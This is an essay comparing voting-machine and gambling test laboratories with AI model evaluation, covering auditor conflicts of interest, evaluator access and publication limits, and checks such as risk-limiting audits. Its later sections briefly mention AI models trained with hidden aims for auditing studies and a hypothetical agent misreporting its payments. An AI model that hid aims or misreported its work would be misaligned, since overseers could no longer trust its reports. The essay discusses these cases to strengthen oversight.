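Other EAC rules are meant to protect the laboratory's independence. A laboratory may not test a system that it helped to develop, and "development" includes any testing for the manufacturer outside a state or federal certification programme. Without this rule, a manufacturer could pay a laboratory to test a system privately and then have the same laboratory test it for certification. The ban covers only that system. It ends only when three years have passed, both the hardware and the software have changed,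 and the system has earned a certificate after tests at a different laboratory.

The laboratory must refuse any payment that depends on the result. The manufacturer can't change laboratories during testing, and if it abandons a test and applies again later, it must return to the same laboratory. This stops it from switching to a more lenient one after poor results. But it can still take its next product elsewhere, so the laboratory has a reason to keep it satisfied.

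Manufacturers may not take part in the tests or be alone with the system during testing. The laboratory must keep a written record of every substantive discussion about testing, cost or results, including phone calls. If a manufacturer tries to exert undue influence, the laboratory must report it immediately, and the EAC will end the test if it confirms the attempt. The written record seems more useful than the duty to report, because a laboratory that had given in to pressure would have to report itself. With the record, an EAC reviewer could see that a test case disappeared the day after a phone call and ask why.

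These rules also explain why someone from SLI watched while a subcontractor tested Hart's voting machines by shaking and heating them. The EAC ignores a subcontractor's conflicts of interest if an employee of the main laboratory supervises the work in person.

The Nevada Gaming Commission sets qualifications, reporting duties and test protocols for the laboratories it registers, along with the grounds for revoking a registration. It can also decide whether a laboratory is suitable, as it does with manufacturers' contractors. One section of its rules forbids certain conduct by manufacturers, distributors and casino operators, and Nevada is well placed to enforce it because it licenses those companies too. A slot machine manufacturer that pressured a laboratory could risk its whole business in the state, while a voting machine manufacturer would mainly risk one test.

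Unlike Nevada, the EAC has no laboratory of its own. FairVote, which campaigns for electoral reform, complained in an older critique, *Clogging the Feedback Loop*, that the agency lacked the money to run tests to check the laboratories' results.

### How payment could bias a result

FairVote considered the conflict of interest obvious. The argument for it has several steps, though, and some are stronger than others:

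1. The manufacturer chooses the laboratory and can choose another one next time.
2. The laboratory needs the repeat business.
3. The manufacturer prefers a lenient laboratory and can tell which one is lenient.
4. The laboratory can be lenient, because some results depend on its judgement.
5. Leniency pays, because exposure is unlikely or would not cost much.

If all five are true, laboratories will tend to pass products that they should fail.

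Hardly anyone disputes that manufacturers choose their laboratories, or that laboratories want repeat business. But manufacturers don't always want leniency. A slot game that pays too much costs the casino money and embarrasses the manufacturer, so both want the laboratory to catch it. The manufacturer's interests differ from the public's when a fault harms someone other than the customer, or when it may never come to light. For example, fixing a security flaw that nobody has yet exploited costs the manufacturer money now, while leaving it may cost nothing.

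How lenient a laboratory can be also depends on the test. It could hardly approve a game with a 70 percent payback in Nevada, because anyone with the reel strips can recalculate the payback. In a penetration test, it could assign a less skilled tester and stop when the budgeted hours ran out, and nobody could prove that it had meant to miss anything. Leniency doesn't require dishonesty, since an engineer who has worked pleasantly with a client for years may give it the benefit of the doubt.

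Whether leniency is profitable for a laboratory depends on numbers that are hard to find. If leniency raises the chance of keeping a client by 20 percentage points, and the client is worth $1 million in future profit, the expected gain is $200,000. If exposure would cost the laboratory $20 million, leniency is profitable only when the chance of exposure is below 1 percent. Laboratories tend to emphasise how much they would lose, while critics emphasise how unlikely they are to be caught. Both can be right about these points and still disagree about whether leniency is profitable.

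### An experiment in Gujarat

The best direct evidence comes from factory pollution. In the Indian state of Gujarat, highly polluting plants had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment with this system in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly moved about half of 473 plants to a new system, while the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

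Separate teams then measured the pollution again. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot), but the separate teams found that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, as you would expect if they were invented.

Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the plants reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly under the new one, so incompetence can't explain the false readings.

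The new system combined several changes:

| Change | How it worked | What it did to the auditor's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The plant no longer chose its auditor | A lenient auditor could not expect more work as a reward |
| Central payment | Auditors received a fixed fee from a common pool | The plant could not withhold the fee or bargain it down |
| Re-checks | Another team repeated some of the measurements | A false reading might come to light |
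| Pay for accuracy (second year) | Auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the re-checks | Careful work became more profitable than careless work |

Every plant in the new system got all the changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Central payment alone would probably achieve little, because a plant that still chose its auditor could reward a lenient one. Random assignment would remove that reward, but the auditor could take the fixed fee and do hardly any work. Re-checks deal with both problems if they are frequent enough. A government that copied only the cheapest change could not count on the same result.

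Slot machine and voting machine laboratories are probably much more honest than Gujarat's auditors were, because they face closer supervision and some of them serve many regulators who would all hear about a scandal. But Gujarat's auditors also needed approval from the state's pollution regulator to work, and the threat of losing it evidently did not worry them much. The regulator began assigning auditors at random in 2015.

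### What a laboratory can lose

Laboratories reply that their whole business depends on regulators' trust. A manufacturer pays for a test report only because a regulator will accept it, and a laboratory that loses its accreditation has nothing to sell. This is a good argument if regulators notice bad work and act on it.

Ciber, whose logo was on one of the leaked Diebold disks, had tested the software in most of the country's electronic voting machines. It did so under an earlier system, in which the National Association of State Election Directors approved laboratories. When the EAC took over in 2006, it offered interim accreditation to existing laboratories and sent an assessor to inspect them. The EAC did not accredit Ciber after the assessor found that it was not following its own quality control procedures and could not document that it had done all the required tests.

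A new regulator did carry out the threat. But the previous system had let Ciber test machines for years, and the machines stayed in use. The EAC also kept the problem quiet. The public learned of it from *The New York Times* in January 2007, two months after an election in which many people had voted on equipment that Ciber had tested. This shows that a laboratory can keep a good reputation for a long time if nobody checks its work. It doesn't prove that Ciber was trying to please its clients, since poor records can also come from sloppiness.

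In October 2008 the EAC suspended the accreditation of SysTest, the laboratory now called SLI, over problems with its test methods, records and staff qualifications. SysTest corrected the problems and regained its accreditation the following year.

### Two laboratories

A regulator that depends on only two laboratories may hesitate to suspend one. If the EAC suspended SLI today, Pro V&V would have to take on all federal testing, and the four systems that SLI was testing in late November would have to wait or move there.

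The laboratories also have few customers. SLI or Pro V&V would lose a quarter of its current federal test campaigns if it lost one of its four systems. SLI may be able to absorb that loss more easily because its parent company, GLI, also earns money from gambling work. But GLI also has more to lose from a scandal, since gambling regulators might start to doubt its slot machine reports.

More laboratories would make it easier to suspend a bad one. But manufacturers would also have more chances to find a lenient one, and each laboratory would have less work and a stronger reason to please manufacturers. Adding laboratories therefore helps most if someone other than the manufacturer decides which laboratory gets the work.

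Testing in gambling is similarly concentrated in GLI and BMM. People also move between laboratories and regulators, as Travis Foley did when he left Nevada's Gaming Control Board and later worked for BMM. Former regulators bring useful knowledge of the rules, but a regulator's staff may go easier on a laboratory where they hope to work.

### The dismissal of the EAC's commissioners

Congress designed the EAC to resist control by one party. No more than two of its four commissioners may belong to the same party. The party leaders in Congress each recommend candidates to the president, according to the Institute for Responsive Government.

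The commission lost its last three members on 9 July 2026. President Trump removed the two Democrats, Thomas Hicks and Benjamin Hovland, and the remaining Republican, Christy McCormick, resigned, according to the Associated Press' *Donald Trump ousts election commission members* (2026). The fourth commissioner, Donald Palmer, had left on 30 April. Democracy Docket, a news site founded by a Democratic election lawyer, reports in *Federal voting commission says it can’t change rules after Trump sacked leadership* that McCormick resigned "under pressure".

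The White House said the president could remove people who "may not be totally aligned" with the task of securing elections, citing a late June Supreme Court ruling that gave presidents more freedom to dismiss members of independent agencies. Democrats and voting rights advocates condemned the move, according to NPR's *President Trump cleans house at the bipartisan Election Assistance Commission* (2026). The White House gave no specific reason, but the commission had declined to add a proof-of-citizenship requirement to the national voter registration form, as Trump had ordered. A federal judge had blocked that order. Nothing suggests that the president acted because of a laboratory's findings, though some people feared he would next use the empty commission to decertify voting machines before the November elections.

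So far the staff have kept the certification programme going. They can still certify systems under existing policies, and they approved VotingWorks' system in September. This was partly the result of planning. On 29 April, the day before Palmer left, all four commissioners voted to give the executive director and general counsel new four-year terms and to update the agency's succession plan (U.S. Election Assistance Commission, *Reappointment of Executive Director and General Counsel*, 2026). Hovland said the commissioners had tried to set up procedures that would work without them (Stella, *Despite Trump’s efforts to kneecap it*, 2026).

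But the staff can't make new policy or change the voting standard, so version 2.1 of the guidelines can't take effect until there are commissioners to adopt it. Barbara Simons, who sits on the EAC's board of advisors, told Stella that "we're frozen in time". Revoking a laboratory's accreditation also takes a vote of the commissioners, so for now the EAC apparently can't impose its most serious penalty. If NIST's accreditation programme withdrew its own approval, the EAC's rules would still call for the laboratory's suspension.

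A government can also weaken the EAC by leaving seats vacant. The commission had too few members to make decisions from December 2010 to January 2015 and again from March 2018 to February 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It had no commissioners for three years of the first gap.

### A tester whose client wanted more

Testers can also come under political pressure. In spring 2025 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked a small company called Mojave Research to examine a Dominion voting system that Puerto Rico had used in its 2024 election. Mojave had never tested election equipment, according to Lyngaas's *When they didn’t find fraud while testing a voting machine*. It did the work in six weeks in the basement of its chief executive, Jason Wareham. It found serious security weaknesses, but no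 evidence that anyone had exploited them or changed votes.

The second finding disappointed Kurt Olsen, a lawyer whom Trump had enlisted to look for foreign interference in elections. Unnamed sources told Reuters that Olsen repeatedly told the team it was "clearly doing it wrong", and that he accused Mojave of secretly taking money from the billionaire George Soros (Landay, Banco and Stewart, April 2026). Wareham denied the accusation in a sworn declaration and gave ODNI the company's financial records. In October 2025 ODNI told Mojave to stop work.

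ODNI says the contract ended only because Mojave had finished its analysis. A White House spokesman called the Reuters report "misinformation" from disgruntled leakers. But in Defense One's *The government was ready to expand its voting-security work* (2026), Mojave's executives say officials had asked them to expand the team from about 10 people to about 60 and had authorised a second phase. Wareham believes the failure to find fraud was part of the reason for the cancellation, but he does not claim to have direct proof that the White House ordered it.

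The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Mojave had delivered its report on the Puerto Rico system in July, so ODNI could truthfully say this job was complete, but that doesn't explain why it dropped the second phase. Mojave's lack of experience with elections might have been a fair reason to choose another company, but ODNI did not give that reason, and Mojave says the officials who supervised the work accepted its findings.

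ODNI had not published the report by August 2026. Liberty Vote, which bought Dominion's election business, said it had not received a copy. Without one, the company can't use the report to fix its machines. According to the Miami Herald, a second ODNI report on voting machine flaws was also unpublished in June.

The manufacturer neither chose nor paid Mojave, so the usual conflict of interest did not arise. If Mojave's account is right, people around the client pressured it to find something wrong. Public funding protects a tester from pressure by the manufacturer, but not from pressure by a government that has already decided what the tester should find.

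Political appointees similarly asked the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps states protect their elections, to acquire a voting machine secretly and hack it, according to *Trump Appointees Asked a Federal Cybersecurity Agency* (Mannix and Clark, 2026). The agency did not do so. Testers normally try to break into voting machines, but if they work in secret, nobody outside can check where the machine came from or what they did to it. Mannix and Clark also report that some state authorities no longer trusted the administration enough to share information with the agency.

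### Who pays for AI evaluations

Some AI evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, are publicly funded. METR has relied mainly on donations and has declined payment from developers for its evaluations. Some commercial firms, such as the security company Irregular, sell testing to developers and so have the same conflict of interest as a slot machine laboratory.

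Auditors funded by donations or taxes still have conflicts of interest, though weaker ones. Jaan Tallinn, who has funded several AI safety organisations, was also an early investor in Anthropic. The UK's institute is part of a government department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain and that signed cooperation agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. That year, the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute and focused its mission more on competitiveness. It is hard to say whether any of this has affected a particular finding.

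Access is probably a bigger problem than money. Anyone can test a released model as a customer, but an evaluator needs the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or a version without its filters. Only a handful of companies make frontier models, so an evaluator that annoys one could lose access to much of what it studies. Even an evaluator that works for free therefore needs to stay on good terms with developers, much as a paid laboratory needs repeat business.

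Developers can also control what evaluators publish. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text, because METR had seen confidential information. A company has a legitimate interest in keeping trade secrets out of such a report, but readers can't tell whether it also removed criticism. Disclosing the arrangement, as METR did, is much better than hiding it.

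### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator with good formal access still needs employees at the AI company who are willing to explain what it is looking at. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

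The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

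Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI is right that the researchers broke a rule without seeing what they shared and what the company had allowed them to share. Even if they did break it, the rule could be a bad one for people whose work includes helping an outside evaluator. Either way, an employee at another company who gets a difficult question from an evaluator now has a reason to ask a lawyer before answering.

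The law offers such employees limited help. California's SB 53 protects certain staff who report catastrophic risks to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or company managers. It does not include private evaluators such as METR among those recipients.

### Changing who chooses, who pays and who gets in

Under a pooled fee, every developer would pay a levy into a common fund that pays the auditors. If ten audits a year cost $1 million each and five developers shared the cost equally, each would pay $2 million whatever the auditors found. One precedent is the board that oversees company auditors in the United States, which gets its money from a compulsory levy, mainly on listed companies. For voting machines, the change would need an act of Congress because, as FairVote points out, the EAC has no legal authority to collect testing fees from manufacturers.

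A pool would do little if developers still chose their auditors, so a public body would also have to assign them. For voting machines, it could toss a coin between SLI and Pro V&V, so that neither could win work by being lenient. This would sometimes slow testing, because a laboratory that already knows a system can test a new version faster and reuse more of its earlier results. For AI, the body would need a separate list of auditors for each subject, since an expert on dangerous biology may know little about cyberattacks. Several of those lists would be very short at first.

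Companies would probably resist having auditors assigned to them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Senate voted to have a board assign credit rating agencies to certain investments, because the banks selling the investments had been choosing and paying the agencies that rated them. Congress weakened the proposal, requiring the Securities and Exchange Commission only to study the idea and giving it the power to act. The commission never set up an assignment system.

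If a public body assigns auditors, political pressure could also affect the choice. An official who could choose any auditor could pick one who would reach the desired conclusion, or drop one who had not. A public lottery among qualified auditors would reduce this risk compared with case-by-case decisions, though it would still matter who decided which auditors were qualified.

Neither remedy helps an auditor who can't see the model. A law could guarantee access by listing what a developer must provide, such as the model without its filters, records of earlier tests, interviews with staff and a minimum number of weeks. It could also protect employees who answer an auditor's questions honestly. The developer could have 30 days to ask for the removal of trade secrets or dangerous technical details, but no veto over the conclusions. A neutral referee could decide disputes. Auditors should always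 be free to publish a list of what they asked for and did not get, which would reveal very little to a competitor.

Guaranteed access also creates a security risk, because a developer could no longer refuse an auditor whose security it considered poor. The body that keeps the list of auditors would therefore have to set security requirements for them.

Re-checks would be the easiest part of the Gujarat system to add to a law like the one in Illinois, because they can work even if developers keep hiring their own auditors. If a second team repeated a random 20 percent of an auditor's tests, an auditor who had falsified five results would have about a 67 percent chance of having at least one of them re-checked (1 − 0.8⁵). Automated AI tests are also easier to repeat than pollution readings, because the second team can give a saved model the same questions, whereas the smoke measured in a pollution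 reading has blown away by the time a second team arrives. An expert's attempts to trick the model are harder to repeat, so the second team would need complete records of them.

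## What certified machines were later found to contain

Re-examining an approved product is also the best way to learn how much the original tests missed. Several American states have paid for such reviews of their voting machines, and most of the findings were bad. The laboratory isn't always to blame for a fault in a certified machine, because the standard may not have covered it or someone may have introduced it after the tests.

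### California's review

In 2007, Debra Bowen, California's Secretary of State, hired the University of California to re-examine voting systems the state had already approved. The systems, made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, served 43 of the state's 58 counties, according to UC Santa Barbara. The review involved 42 researchers, according to Blaze's *California voting systems code review now released*. Some of them read documents, some read source code, and "red teams" tried to break into the machines.

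*Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes much better working conditions than those in North Carolina's viewing room. Eight reviewers had six weeks with more than 800,000 lines of Sequoia's code, in a locked and alarmed room at Berkeley, with debuggers and other tools. Even so, they estimated that a trained engineer can inspect only about 100 lines an hour, so reading everything once would have taken 8,000 hours. They concentrated on the code that mattered most for security and moved on once they had found several weaknesses of one kind. They could not compile the whole system or confirm that the code matched the machines in use.

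Sequoia had hard-coded the secret keys that protected election results into its software, and had apparently used the same keys in every machine it sold. Anyone who got hold of a machine in another state could extract the keys that protected California's results. The reviewers also found that a device that prepared smart cards for voters, which was supposed to refuse further attempts after two wrong PINs, stopped beeping but kept accepting them.

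Anyone who typed three wrong PINs would have found that last fault, but Sequoia and its test laboratory both missed it. A laboratory can also leave part of a product out of its tests. Wagner, Jefferson and Bishop (2006), in *Security Analysis of the Diebold AccuBasic Interpreter*, reviewed Diebold code for California partly because the laboratories had not thoroughly tested the scripts that ran on the machines.

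Other faults had more to do with what the tests were meant to check. The test specifications that Blaze and colleagues saw mostly covered whether correct input produced correct results, while an attacker supplies incorrect input on purpose. In *Source Code Review of the Hart InterCivic Voting System*, Inguva, Rescorla and colleagues (2007) stressed that Hart's unprotected network connections were part of the system's design rather than bugs. The design let a county computer replace a voting machine's software without proving its identity. A laboratory that checked whether the machine followed its design would have passed it.

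All three systems could also spread a virus. Wagner's *Report on the California top-to-bottom review* describes how one person with no special access could infect a single voting machine. That machine could infect the county's central computer after the election, and the central computer could then infect every other machine in the county.

Bowen withdrew the state's approval of all three systems on 3 August 2007 and immediately approved them again with conditions, as Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use* reported. She mostly limited Diebold and Sequoia touchscreens to one per polling place. If one crashed, officials had to remove it from service and check all its votes by hand, according to EFF. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review*, an archive of the decisions, shows that the state was still revising Sequoia's conditions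 in October 2009.

Schneier's *More on the California Voting Machine Review* reports that California completely withdrew its approval of ES&S's InkaVote Plus system, which Los Angeles County used, because ES&S had not complied with the review. The state conditionally approved the system the following January, after researchers had examined it too.

### Ohio's review

Ohio's Secretary of State, Jennifer Brunner, organised a similar study that autumn. *Project EVEREST* (Brunner, 2007) describes several teams working separately for nine weeks on systems from ES&S, Hart and Premier (Diebold's new name). MicroSolved, a security company, attacked the machines without seeing any source code, while university teams also had the code. The manufacturers supplied equipment, training and confidential documents.

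Both MicroSolved and the university teams found serious weaknesses in all three systems. A voter could change the calibration of an ES&S touchscreen in about a minute, so that a touch for one candidate counted for another, while looking much like anyone else voting. A person left alone with a Hart scanner for 60 seconds could replace its software. Access to the code helped the university teams explain the causes, and they discovered old and undocumented features in Hart's software that MicroSolved had little chance of finding without it.

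Butler, Enck and colleagues report in *Systemic Issues in the Hart InterCivic and Premier Voting Systems* that their team found more than 25 new vulnerabilities in Hart's system and doubled the number publicly known in Premier's, which several earlier teams had already studied. The team was finding flaws faster at the end of its nine-week study than at the beginning, which suggests that many remained. Like Premier's earlier touchscreen, its new electronic poll book would install any software on a memory card as long as the file had the right name.

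SysTest (now SLI) checked whether counties were running the certified versions. It found an ES&S touchscreen with outdated software and concluded that nobody knew which versions the counties had. Checking an ES&S or Premier machine meant taking it apart, which was impractical around an election, so Ohio had no good way to tell whether counties' machines had acquired further faults since certification. Brunner blamed the security weaknesses on the standard as well as the companies, because federal regulators had never required safeguards that were normal elsewhere in the computer industry.

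Brunner also asked 12 county election officials, six from each party, to review the findings. Those who read the universities' report called some of its language "over-hyped" and wanted it to rate how likely each attack was. They worried that the report could damage confidence in elections. They still gave each part of it between 4.3 and 4.7 out of 5 for overall quality.

### Georgia's ballot-marking devices

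Georgia uses Dominion's ImageCast X, a touchscreen that prints a paper ballot with the voter's choices as text and as a QR code. The scanner counts the QR code. In 2020 a federal court let the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against the state have the device examined. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan and Drew Springall of Auburn University examined it for about 12 weeks without any source code.

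Researchers found that malicious software could change votes from one candidate to another, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, and that it could spread from a county's central election computer to all of its touchscreens. Some of the problems arose after certification. Halderman concluded that a 2020 software update had left Georgia's devices vulnerable, the newspaper reports. Most of the other flaws were in a version that the EAC had certified in 2019 under its 2005 standard, which predates the current requirement for penetration testing.

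The judge sealed the findings but let the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) review them. CISA's *Vulnerabilities Affecting Dominion Voting Systems ImageCast X* (2022) listed nine vulnerabilities and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited them in an election. Roughly a dozen states used the machines, according to CyberScoop. After the court released a redacted version of the sealed report in 2023, Halderman wrote on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy that the findings gave no sign that newer voting equipment was more secure than the machines researchers had studied 10 to 20 years earlier.

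### Whether a real attacker would have the same access

Manufacturers gave similar replies in each case. Sequoia Voting Systems (2007) called California's study an "unrealistic worst case scenario", performed in a laboratory by experts with "unfettered access to the machines". Hart InterCivic (2007) objected that the red teams had tested the technology without the people and procedures that protect it. In Georgia, the reply was that Halderman had found the flaws only because of his unique access.

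California's red teams deliberately made no assumptions about procedures, according to Bishop's *Overview of Red Team Reports* (2007). Their results therefore show what an attacker with a certain kind of access could do, but give little indication of how likely anyone is to get that access. According to CISA (2022), exploiting the Georgia flaws would require physical access to a touchscreen, access to the central election computer, or a chance to alter files before officials loaded them. CISA's executive director, Brandon Wales, told CNN that states' standard procedures would detect an attack and often prevent it, WISH-TV reported in *Federal review says Dominion software flaws haven’t been exploited in elections*.

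Dominion's lawyers hired MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, to assess Halderman's claims. In its *Independent Technical Review* (2022), MITRE judged the proposed attacks operationally infeasible. But it assumed that Georgia's procedures would keep attackers away from the equipment, which critics considered the weakest part of the analysis.

Events in Georgia support the critics. In January 2021 outsiders copied the election software in rural Coffee County, including complete copies from the central computer, a scanner and the touchscreens. Skoglund (2022), an expert for the plaintiffs, found that at least ten people had received the material by June. The county's election director also gave two visitors more than 13 hours of access to the equipment, which was more than most attackers could hope for.

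Attackers seem to need source code less than the manufacturers suggested. MicroSolved and Halderman both worked without it, and California's researchers said that attacks on Sequoia's machines required no knowledge of the code, according to ABC News' *E-Voting OK With New Security*. Physical access is easier to restrict, but every voter spends time alone with a touchscreen. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, officials told a court that locks, seals, poll workers and audits protect Georgia's machines, while Halderman testified that someone behind a privacy screen could reprogram one in seconds or minutes.

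The manufacturers have a good argument that these flaws did not make stolen elections likely, but it does little to defend the certificates. The machines' safety depended on procedures that nobody had certified, and Ohio found that these varied from county to county.

Some faults in certified machines cause miscounts without any attack. In a city election in Williamson County, Tennessee, in October 2021, seven of 18 Dominion scanners reported fewer ballots than voters had put through them. Local officials noticed the discrepancy when they compared the two counts. The EAC investigated and found an error in the certified software that the testing laboratory had missed. After misreading the code on one ballot, a scanner could treat the ballots that followed as provisional and leave them out of its totals.

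### Three cases from gambling

The best-known gambling cases involve deliberate cheating. In the late 1980s Nevada's regulators accused American Coin, a Las Vegas company that ran machines in bars and shops, of programming video poker and keno machines to withhold the biggest jackpots. The company lost its licences and paid a $1 million fine. Its programmer, Larry Volk, was shot dead in 1990 before he could testify. The rigged programs were apparently not the ones Nevada had approved, so the failure was in not checking what the machines were running, and reading the approved code more carefully would not have helped.

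Eddie Tipton was the information security director of the Multi-State Lottery Association, which ran draws for many American lotteries, and he wrote some of its random number software. He added code that took effect on three dates a year, if the draw fell on certain days of the week and after a certain time. The generator then used a formula that let him narrow the possible winning numbers to a few hundred combinations. He and his associates won prizes in several states. He pleaded guilty in 2017, and an Iowa judge sentenced him to up to 25 years in prison.

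An outside firm had audited the generator, but the Associated Press reported in 2016 that a forensic examination had found the extra code was added afterwards. Statistical tests would have been very unlikely to catch the code even if it had been there during the audit. A laboratory testing on a random day had less than a 1 percent chance of picking one of Tipton's dates, and even then the numbers would have looked random. A reviewer reading the final code might well have asked why a lottery program checked the date.

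In the third case, a group based in St Petersburg beat some older Aristocrat slot machines without tampering with them. Brendan Koerner reported in *WIRED* in 2017 that the group had worked out how the machines' random number generators operated. A player filmed about two dozen spins on a phone and sent the video to colleagues, who calculated the machine's position in its sequence. The phone then vibrated a fraction of a second before each good moment to press the button. One player took about $21,000 from a St Louis casino in two days in June 2014, and a federal court later sent him and two others to prison.

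Ron Harris had exploited the same kind of weakness in keno two decades earlier. A predictable generator can still pass statistical tests, so the fault lay mostly in the standard of the time. The machines also stayed in use after that standard became outdated, because faster computers had made the generator's method easier to break than when Aristocrat designed it.

### Faults that examiners caught in time

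Examiners also stop faulty products, usually with much less publicity. In July 2005 California tested 96 Diebold touchscreen voting machines in a simulated election day and refused to approve them because so many printers jammed and screens froze. Running many machines at once revealed a reliability problem that tests on a few machines could easily miss.

In May 2007 Florida hired experts to review Diebold software as part of the state's certification process. *Software Review and Security Analysis of the Diebold Voting Machine Software* (Gardner, Yasinsac and colleagues, 2007) reported flaws that July, and Florida told the company to fix the most serious ones before it would approve the system. In January 2020 Texas refused to certify Dominion's Democracy Suite 5.5-A because state examiners had found several hardware and software problems. Georgia was then introducing the same version.

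In each of these cases, a state caught a problem after federal testing, so the cases are partly evidence against the federal laboratories. The problems that laboratories catch themselves are harder to count. For example, the detailed results of SLI's code review for Hart's Verity Vanguard are proprietary, and gambling laboratories don't generally publish how many games they send back. The confidentiality that protects manufacturers also makes the laboratories' successes less visible than their failures, which are reported in court cases and newspapers.

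### Why famous failures don't give a failure rate

The number of public scandals is a poor measure of what share of faults the laboratories catch, because most faults never come to light. Suppose 300 products with serious faults arrive at the laboratories. If the laboratories catch 270, perhaps five of the 30 that get through become scandals. The public may still hear of only five if the laboratories catch just 30 and let 270 through.

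The California and Ohio reviews are better evidence than scandals, because both states examined the main systems they were using rather than machines chosen because they had failed. Reviewers found serious security weaknesses in every system they examined, across four manufacturers. Federal certification evidently provided very little assurance about security for that generation of machines. The reviews are much less informative about how well laboratories caught ordinary counting errors, which the reviewers were not trying to measure.

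A regulator can estimate how many faults reviewers miss by having two teams work separately and comparing their lists. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which suggests a total of 30. Together the teams found 25 different faults, leaving about five. The true number is usually higher, because some faults are easy for everyone to find and some are hard for everyone. This calculation doesn't suit Ohio's results, because Butler and colleagues began by looking for flaws that earlier teams had reported.

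The regulator could also plant faults in a test product. If it hid 20 and the laboratory found 15, the estimated detection rate would be 75 percent, although with so few faults the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 51 to 91 percent. Researchers have tried something similar by training hidden aims into AI models and asking auditors to find them (see the next section). No gambling or election regulator appears to publish results from planted faults.

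### Counting the paper

Elections and casinos are also protected because someone can check the results without trusting the software. *Analysis of an electronic voting system*, an early study of Diebold's code, warned that any paperless system might have similar flaws despite its certification, and recommended paper ballots that voters could verify. The current federal standard, VVSG 2.0, goes further and requires software independence, which means that an error in a system's software can't cause an undetectable change in the result.

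A risk-limiting audit uses paper ballots to check who won. Officials draw ballots at random and read them by hand until the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won. If it never does, they count every ballot. With a risk limit of 5 percent, the audit has at most a 5 percent chance of failing to correct a wrong result.

The number of ballots an audit must check depends mainly on the margin. In a two-candidate race, one common method needs an average of roughly 2 × ln(1/risk limit) ÷ margin² ballots if the reported result is right. With a 5 percent risk limit, a 10-point margin requires about 600 ballots (2 × 3.0 ÷ 0.01), even in a state with millions of voters, and a 2-point margin requires about 15,000.

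The audit also needs a trustworthy paper record. DEF CON Voting Village, a group that lets hackers examine voting equipment, points out that nobody can audit paperless touchscreens this way. Some ballot-marking devices print the voter's choices as both text and a QR code. An audit that reads the text would catch a device that altered only the QR code, but if the device altered both, the paper would confirm the wrong vote unless the voter had noticed. In a 2020 experiment by Matthew Bernhard, Halderman and colleagues, machines secretly changed one choice on each printed ballot, and only 6.6 percent of unprompted voters told a poll worker. Georgia's hand count of about 5 million presidential votes in November 2020 confirmed the winner, but it could not completely rule out that devices had changed votes in both the text and the QR code.

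### Following the money

Casinos check results through their accounts. Each slot machine records how much players have bet and won, and the casino compares the share of bets it kept with the theoretical share. A lone tester needs about six months to collect the 2.7 million plays that might distinguish a game that pays back 90 percent of bets from one that pays back 88 percent. A casino with 100 copies of the game, each played 5,000 times a day by customers, collects that many in less than six days.

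The St Louis casino discovered the Aristocrat scheme when its accounting system showed that several machines had paid out far more than they should have. The casino could see that something was wrong without understanding the random number generator.

The same method could have exposed American Coin. A royal flush comes up about once in 40,000 hands of video poker, so a fair machine should deal about ten in 400,000 hands and has less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of dealing none. But American Coin operated the machines and had no reason to report that they were paying too little, so the accounts could have protected players only if someone else had examined them.

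Lotteries hold too few draws for statistics to reveal tampering. Investigators identified Tipton through the attempts to claim his prize. He had bought a ticket in Iowa worth about $16.5 million, and the lottery refused to pay the lawyers and companies that tried to claim it without naming the buyer. Investigators eventually published security camera footage of the purchase, and people who knew Tipton recognised him.

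### What could play this part for AI

Each of these checks relies on a record that the software can't rewrite and a person who can tell what the result should have been. Some uses of AI have both. If an AI agent reports that it paid 40 invoices but the bank statement, which the agent can't edit, shows 41 payments, the company has found a problem without knowing anything about the model's weights.

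| Use of AI | Possible outside check | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a mathematical proof | A separate proof-checking program | A correct proof of the wrong statement |
| Writing software | Tests that the model can't see or change | A back door that no test triggers |
| Paying bills or moving goods | Bank statements and stock counts | A harmful action that doesn't affect the totals |
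| Reading medical scans | Later diagnoses of the same patients | Harm to patients who never return |
| Giving personal advice | Surveys or complaints, which are weak evidence | Bad advice that users liked |
| Refusing to help with weapons | Almost nothing until someone is caught or an attack happens | Most successful misuse |

For routine decisions, a company could copy the ballot audit directly. Suppose an insurer uses a model to decide 100,000 claims, and human experts review a random 300 without seeing the model's answers. If they find no errors, the insurer can be 95 percent confident that the model's error rate is below about 1 percent. The insurer should choose the sample only after the model has decided all the claims, as with rerunning a model's requests.

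Sampling like this works badly for rare and serious harm. If the model makes one disastrous decision among the 100,000, the sample has only a 0.3 percent chance of including it. Election auditors can safely ignore errors too rare to show up in a sample, because a few wrong votes rarely change the winner. But one conversation in which a model helps someone build a biological weapon could matter more than all the others combined.

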